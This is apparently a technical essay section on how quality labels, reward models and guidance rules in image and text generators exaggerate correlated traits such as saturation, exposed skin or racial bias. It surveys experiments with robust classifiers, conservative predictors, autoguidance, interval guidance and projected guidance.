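where $G$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt, $R$ the scorer and $K$ a term that regularizes the noise. The scorers included LAION's predictor and several reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. The generator never learned a quality label, so this is optimization and not conditioning, but the two are close relatives. If $K$ is the logarithm of the noise's probability density, the search looks for the peak of the base distribution multiplied by $e^{\lambda R}$, which has the same form as the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

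One set of prompts named a person's race and gender and an innocuous activity, such as holding a cellphone, with no mention of exposed skin or not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content. Optimizing for PickScore, a widely used reward model, raised the share of images that a separate classifier flagged as NSFW. The average increase was 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. With one generator, the flagged share rose by 25 points. Exposed skin also increased, 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

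Another set of prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", did not specify race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for noise that would make the generator draw a particular kind of subject, such as an Asian woman, then optimized the noise for a higher score. Of the images that started with a non-White subject, 89% ended with a White one under the reward model HPS, 76% under ImageReward and 36% under CLIP. The vast majority of images that started with a White subject also ended with one.

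Because the starting noise was unusual, any disturbance might have returned the image to the generator's default doctor. To test whether the scorers pushed in a particular direction, Abdel Magid and colleagues also *minimized* the scores. The subjects then mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the others came to look Black. The scorers therefore did push in a direction, though the default may have added to the effect. The way the team measured race is a weakness that is harder to dismiss. They compared each image's CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had stated their race. Some of the scorers were also built from CLIP, so optimization could have changed the features used in the measurement more than it changed the visible face.

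The scorers' ratings of fixed images support the result. In sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward on average ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the difference between a scorer's ratings of women and men tracked the share of women in that occupation in US labor statistics. Features that were only common among people in a job thus raised the ratings of pictures of someone doing it.

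Skin and race are named correlates, and both increased along with the score, which most of the experiments in the previous section could not show. But nobody measured the pictures' quality apart from these traits. The results fit strength 1 if quality rose less than the traits did, and strength 3 if viewers would have preferred the originals. That preference is plausible when someone asks for a woman with a phone and gets a picture of her undressed.

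### Quality tags in image models

A developer can use a quality score without giving it to the generator as input. For ERNIE-Image, Baidu's team sorted its training images into 10,000 categories and sampled the higher-scoring images in each category more often. Without quality tags, users of such a model can ask for more quality than the training mixture contains only through ordinary words in the prompt.

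*Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an anime generator trained on 337,000 illustrations from the image board Danbooru. Each training caption begins with a quality tag, followed by the year and then shuffled content tags. The quality tag is "masterpiece", "good score", "bad score" or "worse score", depending on the votes and favorites the image received from the site's users, so the tag partly measures popularity.

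Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the illustrations show a popular character, and that fans' votes earn 30% of these the "masterpiece" tag, compared with 10% of the rest. Exact conditioning on the tag then raises the character's share from 5% to 14%. If the prompt names a different character, the tag can't bring in the popular one, but it can still change what the prompt leaves open, perhaps the lighting or the background. Similarly, if the prompt includes a year tag, "masterpiece" can't also favor the years when the site's voters were most generous. The exaggeration should therefore be smaller with detailed prompts and largest when the prompt asks only for a "masterpiece".

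Before models had such tags, users got a similar effect by adding stock phrases that often accompany admired pictures online. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) took the 15 most common of these phrases from human-written prompts, combined them at random into six groups, and measured how adding each group to a plain prompt changed an automatic reward. For prompts made from COCO photo captions, the reward was −0.38 without additions. Adding "digital painting, intricate, fantasy" raised it to −0.20, while "highly detailed, elegant, smooth" lowered it to −0.41. The group that helped most with COCO did well on another set of prompts and poorly on a third.

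These phrases are caption words, not trained quality labels, but they show the correlate unusually clearly. A user who adds "digital painting, fantasy" to improve a photograph of a kitchen is asking for a different kind of picture, yet the reward increases. Users also say that "masterpiece" and numbered tags such as "score_9" impose a house style, but this evidence is anecdotal. Measuring the effect would require generating images from the same prompts and starting noise, changing only the tag, then having people rate the results and using software to track saturation, style and subject.

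### Return tokens in dialogue

Text models have been tested more carefully in this way, at least for mild requests. Korbak and colleagues used the labeler to judge the results of their control-token test, but Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, also used human judges.

Sodhi and colleagues used three collections of conversations between customers and service agents. A small language model wrote candidate replies for the agent, and each reply was labeled 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's actual reply, as measured automatically by BERTScore, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the model with the label in its input, as in a decision transformer, and set the label to 1 when generating new replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on all replies without labels and, separately, on only the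 replies labeled 1. The table gives the share of new replies that would be labeled 1.

| Conversations | Base model | Tuned on all replies | Tuned on replies labeled 1 | Label in the input, 1 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (retail) | 27.6% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| MultiWoz (travel and other services) | 13.0% | 16.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| TaskMaster-3 (film tickets) | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

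The gains are small, and requesting the label does about as well as filtering for it, as in Chen and colleagues' robot tasks. With less training data, the labeled model did better than the filtered one on all three collections because it could also learn from replies labeled 0.

The people who rated 100 examples did not know which model wrote each reply. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave the base model 1.98 for similarity to the human reply and the label-conditioned model 2.36. For relevance to the conversation, which the label did not measure directly, the ratings were 2.62 and 2.85. Chance would not readily explain either difference. Requesting the top label therefore improved relevance, which users want, and this counts against strengths 2 and 3 for requests this mild.

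Predictability may correlate with similarity, since a stock reply is more likely to match what a human agent said. Sodhi and colleagues measured predictability as perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text easier to predict. On the travel conversations, perplexity fell from 49.0 for the base model to 37.8 when they requested a 1, and fine-tuning on all replies accounted for only about three points of that drop. On the retail conversations, perplexity stayed at about 36, so predictability cannot be the general reason that the replies scored better.

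As Sodhi and colleagues raised the standard for a top reply, the model tuned on top replies improved, peaked and then got worse. At the strictest setting, only the human agent's own reply qualifies, so the model is again imitating the data the base model was trained on, and its performance returns to about the base level. So although the curve looks like strength 3, it has a different cause and doesn't require any correlate to have grown.

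### Guidance one word at a time

With two labels, a user can't ask for anything higher than "1" but can still raise the guidance strength. As with images, guided text does not follow the tilted distribution, and a small invented example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose an essay can open in a conventional way or an unusual one, and the base model uses each half the time. Every essay with the conventional opening has a 30% chance of a 10. Of those with the unusual opening, a third have a 60% chance and the rest have none, so their average is 20%. Guidance acts on the opening before the rest of the essay is written, so it uses these averages and multiplies the odds in favor of the conventional opening by $1.5^\gamma$. The tilted distribution instead weights each complete essay according to its own chance of a 10.

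| γ | Guided: conventional opening | Guided: chance of a 10 | Tilted: conventional opening | Tilted: chance of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 42% | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 77% | 37% | 27% | 52% |
| 10 | 98% | 31% | 0.3% | 60% |

Stronger guidance makes the essays more conventional and less likely to get a 10, even though a 10 is its only target. This happens even with a labeler that makes no mistakes and a model that predicts perfectly, because guidance chooses each word by averaging over everything that could follow it. Guidance of this kind exaggerates features that predict the label early in a text, such as a confident opening or a tidy format, and undervalues promise that becomes clear only later.

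The example is built to make the effect large. In a real essay the model makes thousands of choices, most of which barely affect the rating, and it can often recover from a weak start. Still, if a guided language model grew more formulaic as $\gamma$ rose, that would not prove that its labeler rates formulaic texts higher. Testing this would require scoring whole texts from the unguided model.

### Changes that happen together

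Finished outputs seldom show which of several causes produced a feature. In the simplest of Pfrommer and colleagues' guided models, guidance multiplies the distance between the tagged images and the base average by $\gamma$. If images tagged "masterpiece" are one standard deviation more saturated than average, the output at $\gamma = 3$ is three standard deviations more saturated. A rarer tag whose images were already that saturated would give the same result at $\gamma = 1$, and nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the pictures.

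Filtering the training data moves the base toward the tagged images. If a developer removes dull images until the average saturation is 0.5, guidance at $\gamma = 3$ raises the output's saturation to 2 instead of 3, because the tagged images now differ less from the average. A quality tag can thus have less effect on a model trained on better-looking data, even though the tagged images haven't changed.

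New image models also tend to change many things at once. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) credit their anime generator's quality to its batch size and dropout settings, higher training resolution, and captions that combine tags with natural language. *Asuka-FM* gives extra weight in training to images with rare tags. An image whose tags each appear on 1% of the illustrations counts about 3.3 times as much as one whose tags each appear on half of them. The labels are therefore only one possible reason for any difference in how "masterpiece" looks in these two models.

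The main limitation of the text studies is that they conditioned on labels that were common to begin with. In Sodhi and colleagues' retail conversations, more than a quarter of the base model's replies would have earned the label, so exact conditioning could have made any flaw at most about four times as common. The maximum is about eight times for their travel conversations and about seven times for the top 15% of documents in one of Cui and colleagues' designs. For LAION's 6.5 subset, it is 3,800 times. The encouraging results for text therefore come from the low end of this range, and the striking audits of image predictors come from the high end.

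## Experiments that change the labeler, the target or the guidance rule

To find what causes an exaggerated trait, an experimenter can change the labeler, the target or the guidance rule while keeping the other two fixed. If the exaggeration shrinks, the changed component contributed to it, unless the change only weakened the push toward the label. A fair comparison therefore keeps the strength of that push constant or reports results at several strengths.

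### Classifiers that resist small alterations

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, which ordinary training constrains only loosely. A small fluctuation in the classifier's output can have a steep slope without changing any prediction. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* supports this concern by proving that adding the same function of the image to every class's raw score changes the gradients of those scores but not the predictions or the training loss. The proof does not quite apply to guidance, because guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, where the added function cancels, but the concern about small fluctuations does not depend on the proof.

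To make the gradients more reliable, the team trained a classifier on images altered to fool it. They added diffusion noise to a training image, altered the noisy image in up to seven small steps until the classifier got it wrong, and trained the classifier to label the altered image correctly. They then guided the same diffusion model with this robust classifier and, separately, with an ordinary one.

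At a guidance scale of 4, precision was 0.89 with the robust classifier and 0.86 with the ordinary one, so brittle gradients seem to have reduced fidelity slightly. They explain little of the lost variety, because recall fell from 0.65 without guidance to 0.39 with the robust classifier and 0.37 with the ordinary one.

The team also asked people which of two images was more realistic and closer to its label. The two images in each of the 200 pairs shared a class and a random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one and the rest favored neither. But each classifier ran at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so stronger guidance may account for part of the preference. In the few cases where the ordinary classifier gave the better image, it was better mostly in lighting, saturation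 and focus.

The extra computation occurs during training, where each image may need seven more gradient steps. The method discourages reliance on patterns that a small alteration can erase. It does not discourage reliance on the water around a starfish, which is plainly visible and predicts the label.

### Labelers that distrust unfamiliar designs

A score predictor can also learn to give lower scores where it has no data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, trained such a predictor for design problems. During training, they start from known designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the predicted score, which leads to designs that the predictor may overrate. They then minimize

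$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat q(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\hat q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat q(x)]\big)$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted score. The first term fits the measured scores. The second lowers predictions for the designs that the search found and raises them for known designs. An automatic rule adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the difference between the two averages below a set limit.

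A simpler remedy is to train an ensemble of predictors and search for designs that score well on the predictors' average or lowest prediction. This helps with errors specific to one predictor but not with errors they all share.

Trabucco and colleagues report the best and the median design in a batch of 128. The median is closer to what someone would get by generating a single essay. The table shows the median true score on five of their seven tasks.

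| Task | Best design in the data | Search with one predictor | Search with the lowest of several | Search with a conservative predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot, body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper robot, controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| DNA sequence, binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor, temperature | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |

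The conservative predictor prevented most or all of the damage on the two robot-body tasks, but only about a third on the Hopper controller. It seems to have worked largely by keeping the search close to designs that were already good, since the typical result never clearly beat the best known design. Ensembles helped less, so the single predictor's errors were probably not all specific to that network.

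Caution lowered scores on the other two tasks. The loss on the DNA task is real, because the sequences are scored exactly. The superconductor scores come from another learned model that may share the plain predictor's mistakes, so that loss may be only apparent.

Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true score during the search. With the plain predictor, the score was good after a well-chosen number of steps but soon got worse, while with the conservative predictor it stayed high. This is good evidence that overrated designs cause the decline, although nobody identified the features that the predictor overrated. Raising the limit on the difference between the two averages made the search steadier on the tasks they checked, which fits this explanation less well because a higher limit should make the predictor less conservative.

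### Labels based on expected return

When labels depend on luck, the remedy is to label each attempt with the average return of its actions. In the hypothetical choice between a safe action and a gamble, every safe attempt would be labeled 1 and every gamble 0. A request for 1 would then always produce the safe action, for an average return of 1. With achieved returns as labels, the best request yielded an average of only 0.76.

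*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Paster and colleagues group similar attempts and label each attempt with its group's average return. The Q-learning decision transformer takes its labels from a learned estimate of future return. After training, either method can leave the policy with a target that matches no label it has seen, because the rewards that the program subtracts from the target include luck.

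Relabeling can also lower performance when outcomes depend little on luck. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, the Q-learning version scored below the original decision transformer on all six robot datasets that had scores for both. On one, the Q-learning version scored 55.3 and the original scored 82.7.

Wang and colleagues therefore keep the achieved return as the label and add a *critic*, a network that predicts the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return that follows an action. The policy's training loss becomes

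$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \alpha\,c(u)\,u^2, \qquad u = \frac{R-\mu(\hat a)}{\sigma(\hat a)}$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, $\hat a$ the policy's action and $R$ the requested return. The weight $c(u)$ can penalize an expected shortfall more than an expected surplus.

They tested this on a game with two levers. In one version, the good lever pays a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and the bad one on 10%, but the recorded player pulled the good lever only 10% of the time. Each lever therefore supplies half of the successes, so a policy conditioned exactly on success pulls each lever half the time. This raises the average reward from 0.18 to 0.50, but always pulling the good lever would earn 0.90. Across several versions of the game, the critic-guided policy came close to the best possible reward and the decision transformer did not. Luck in the label kept conditioning below the best possible reward,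 but conditioning still beat the recorded player.

On nine robot datasets, the critic raised the total score from 699.2 to 741.5, but 29.4 points of that gain came from one dataset. The critic is also a learned labeler. As Wang and colleagues increased its weight $\alpha$ during training, performance improved up to a point and then fell. They suspect that the critic overrates actions absent from the data. If so, using a critic to correct for luck reintroduces the problem that Trabucco and colleagues had to solve.

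### Targets inside and beyond the data

Lowering the target is the easiest change. The walker policies that collapsed when given targets above any score in their data had followed lower targets well, so the out-of-range target caused the collapse. Targeting high but ordinary scores also limits how much more common any flaw can become.

Wang and colleagues compared targets from zero up to their usual one. The critic-guided policy followed the targets more closely than the decision transformer, which strayed most on datasets without poor attempts. For their final scores, Wang and colleagues tried targets up to twice the usual one and kept the best result. In a maze task where reaching the goal earns 1, the decision transformer did best on one dataset with a target of 2. No attempt can earn 2, so it probably succeeded because it tends to ignore unusual targets, a tendency Nguyen, Zheng and Grover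 had already found.

A developer who wants higher quality than the training data contain can raise the target in stages. The model generates outputs at a high target that the data still cover, the labeler scores them, and the developer adds them to the training data before setting a slightly higher target. Targets that once required extrapolation then have training examples. In control tasks the environment supplies the new labels, so they are correct apart from the effect of luck.

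With essays, the new labels come from the same labeler, so rescoring removes only the error that varies between ratings. In the earlier Gaussian example, essays generated for a score of +2 would average +1.6 on a fresh rating, because part of the requested score was random rating error. A consistent preference for polish would affect the new rating as much as it did the original.

The earlier curve, in which polish helps up to 3 and then harms, shows what this can lead to. Suppose the developer requests a score two standard deviations above the current average in each round, trains on the results, and restores the original variety before the next round.

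| Round | Average polish | Average fresh rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | −1.27 |

In every round, about 2.3% of the current essays score at least as high as the request, so the generator never has to extrapolate. But by the third round, polish has reached a level that would have required, at the start, requesting a score that only one in a billion essays reached. The ratings rise throughout, so the developer would need an independent judge to know to stop after round 2. Relabeling thus prevents the decline caused by missing data but allows a larger decline from excess polish.

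### What a guidance rule subtracts

The remaining experiments leave the labels alone and change the sampler. To compare them, we can rewrite the aim of classifier-free guidance as

$$\hat x = A + (\gamma-1)(A-B)$$

where $A$ is the forecast with the label and $B$ is a second forecast that the sampler moves away from. Each of the rules below changes $B$ or limits how the sampler uses the difference.

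| Rule | Forecast $B$ | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier-free guidance | Same network, no label | None |
| Guidance by a weaker version | Smaller or less-trained network, same label | None |
| Guidance in an interval | Same network, no label | Applied only at middle noise levels |
| Projected guidance | Same network, no label | Part parallel to $A$ reduced or removed |
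| Degraded condition | Same network, prompt stripped of its content words | None |

### Guidance by a weaker version

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, argue that ordinary guidance mixes two effects, because dropping the label both changes which images the network is trained to generate and makes it less accurate. The FID of one of their networks worsened from 2.56 with class labels to 11.67 without them. Moving away from $B$ therefore strengthens the label's influence and corrects errors at the same time.

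Their method, autoguidance, keeps the label in both forecasts and makes $B$ worse by using a smaller, less-trained network. If the two networks make similar errors but the weaker one's are larger, the difference between their forecasts points away from those errors. In the earlier example, ordinary guidance at $\gamma = 5$ set a target polish of 2.2. If a weaker network, given the label, forecast a polish of 0.5, autoguidance would set a target of only 1.0.

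Karras and colleagues tested the explanation by deliberately damaging the network that had an FID of 2.56. They made two copies and applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values. The copy with 5% dropout had an FID of 4.98, and the copy with 10% had an FID of 15.00. Guiding the first copy with the second at $\gamma = 2.25$ brought the FID to 2.55, which undid the damage. On ImageNet, autoguidance set record FIDs of 1.01 for images 64 pixels wide and 1.25 for images 512 pixels wide, and they report that it did not reduce variety.

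Much of the improvement that people credit to a stronger label may therefore come from correcting the network's errors. If a picture made with a quality tag looks better at a higher $\gamma$, that does not prove that more of the tagged trait is better.

Autoguidance would not remove a labeler's taste, because that taste is in the training data. If both networks have learned it equally well, it cancels from $A-B$, so guidance would not amplify it, but it remains at full strength in $A$. If the weaker network has learned it less well, guidance would still exaggerate it.

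The main drawback of autoguidance is that it needs a second network. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes to avoid this by running the same network twice, once normally and once with dropout switched on.

### Guidance at middle noise levels

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) leaves $B$ unchanged and sets $\gamma$ to 1 except in the middle of sampling. Guidance pushes every sample for a prompt toward a few standard compositions early on, when the image is nearly all noise, and changes little near the end.

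In the two-Gaussian example, applying guidance with $\gamma = 10$ throughout put the median sample at 3.6, although the tilted density peaks at 1.6. Leaving guidance off until $s = 0.5$ lowered the median to 2.1. Also turning it off for the last tenth of the path lowered the median only slightly further, to 2.0. Most of the overshoot therefore comes from the early steps, when the class is still uncertain.

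| Image model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, guidance in an interval | Best γ throughout | Best γ in an interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The largest model needed guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps, so sampling took slightly less compute. The gain came mainly from recall, while precision hardly changed. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, also kept more natural colors and more varied compositions. Much of the sameness and saturation under strong guidance therefore came from when the sampler applied it.

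Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched for the interval and strength that gave the best score, and the new rule has more settings to tune than the old one. Scoring with a different image network moved the best interval for EDM2-XXL to higher noise levels and raised the best strength to 2.9.

### Removing the part that stretches colors

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) splits the difference $A-B$ into a part parallel to $A$ and a part orthogonal to it:

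$$(A-B)_{\parallel} = \frac{\langle A-B,\,A\rangle}{\langle A,\,A\rangle}\,A$$

Adding the parallel part multiplies every value in the forecast by the same factor. If that part equals a tenth of $A$, then $\gamma = 5$ increases all the values by 40%. This raises contrast and saturation without changing what the picture shows. The method, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the parallel part to nearly zero and keeps the orthogonal part. It also rescales the update and adds a form of reverse momentum. In the paper's example images, using the orthogonal part alone improves quality without the excess color. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) combined the projection with a different guidance rule and again got more realistic colors and fewer artifacts.

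Ho and Salimans's saturated dogs left open whether guidance strengthens color because color predicts the class or because guidance extrapolates. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) helps to answer this. It found that colors also became too strong under autoguidance, where both forecasts use the same label, once $\gamma$ passed about 2. The parallel part of the difference between the forecasts made up 50–60% of its size, and a projected version of autoguidance allowed strengths of 2.5 to 3. Extrapolation can therefore over-saturate images even when the guidance does not contrast a label with its absence.

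Projection would also weaken a real preference for vivid color, whatever its source, but it would have much less effect on a preference for a particular subject. Turning a kitchen into a Paris street changes what the picture shows, so most of that change lies in the orthogonal part.

### Comparing with a nearly complete prompt

*Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (Han, Zhang and Wang, 2026) replaces the empty prompt in $B$ with a damaged copy of the user's prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. The method overwrites the vectors of the content words with those of an empty prompt, but keeps the vectors of padding and other special tokens, which have absorbed the general meaning of the prompt. The meaning the two prompts share then largely cancels in $A-B$, so guidance concentrates on the content words.

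With Stable Diffusion 3, FID improved from 35.69 to 34.05, and an automatic score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 91.44 to 92.40. Three other models also improved on both measures, with prompt-matching gains of less than one point. In a separate test with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest gains came from prompts that depend on differences and comparisons.

The choice of tokens to overwrite greatly affected FID, which rose to 47.02 when Han and colleagues overwrote tokens at random without separating content words from the rest. The default version adds almost no computing time.

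The images followed their prompts better, but their scores from a predictor of aesthetic ratings changed by less than 0.1 on all four models, so they gained or lost little of the look that this predictor scores highly.

No experiment in this study degraded a quality label, but the Gaussian formula indicates what would happen. Suppose essays rated 10 average 1.8 in polish and 1.2 in quality, and essays rated 9 average 1.5 and 1.0. Guiding "10" away from "9" at $\gamma = 3$ moves the averages to 2.4 and 1.6, compared with 5.4 and 3.6 when $B$ has no label. The shift is much smaller, but the ratio of polish to quality is still three to two. The direction could change only if polish and quality were related differently in 9s and 10s.

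### Two separate repairs

The labeler and the sampler can be fixed independently. The next table shows combinations of two labelers and two guidance strengths in the Gaussian example, for a request of +2. One labeler has a correlation of 0.9 with polish and 0.6 with quality, and the other has a correlation of 0.6 with polish and 0.9 with quality. The stronger guidance follows the simple model in which $\gamma$ multiplies every difference from the average.

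| Sampler | Labeler that favors polish | Labeler that favors quality |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance at γ = 3 | Polish 5.4, quality 3.6 | Polish 3.6, quality 5.4 |
| Exact conditioning | Polish 1.8, quality 1.2 | Polish 1.2, quality 1.8 |

A better sampler moves the output down a column and keeps polish out of the harmful range, but only a better labeler changes which trait grows more.

The experiments fit this division. Changes to the guidance rule reduced saturation, sameness and network errors, none of which has to come from the labeler. Changes to the labeler helped where it had overrated brittle patterns, unfamiliar designs or lucky attempts. None of these experiments combined changes to both the labeler and the guidance rule, in a generator trained on quality labels, with human judgments of the results.

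For an image model tuned on LAION's highest-scoring pictures, limiting guidance to an interval could therefore restore natural colors and more varied compositions. But if the predictor scores Paris street scenes highest among cityscapes, many of those compositions would still show Paris.
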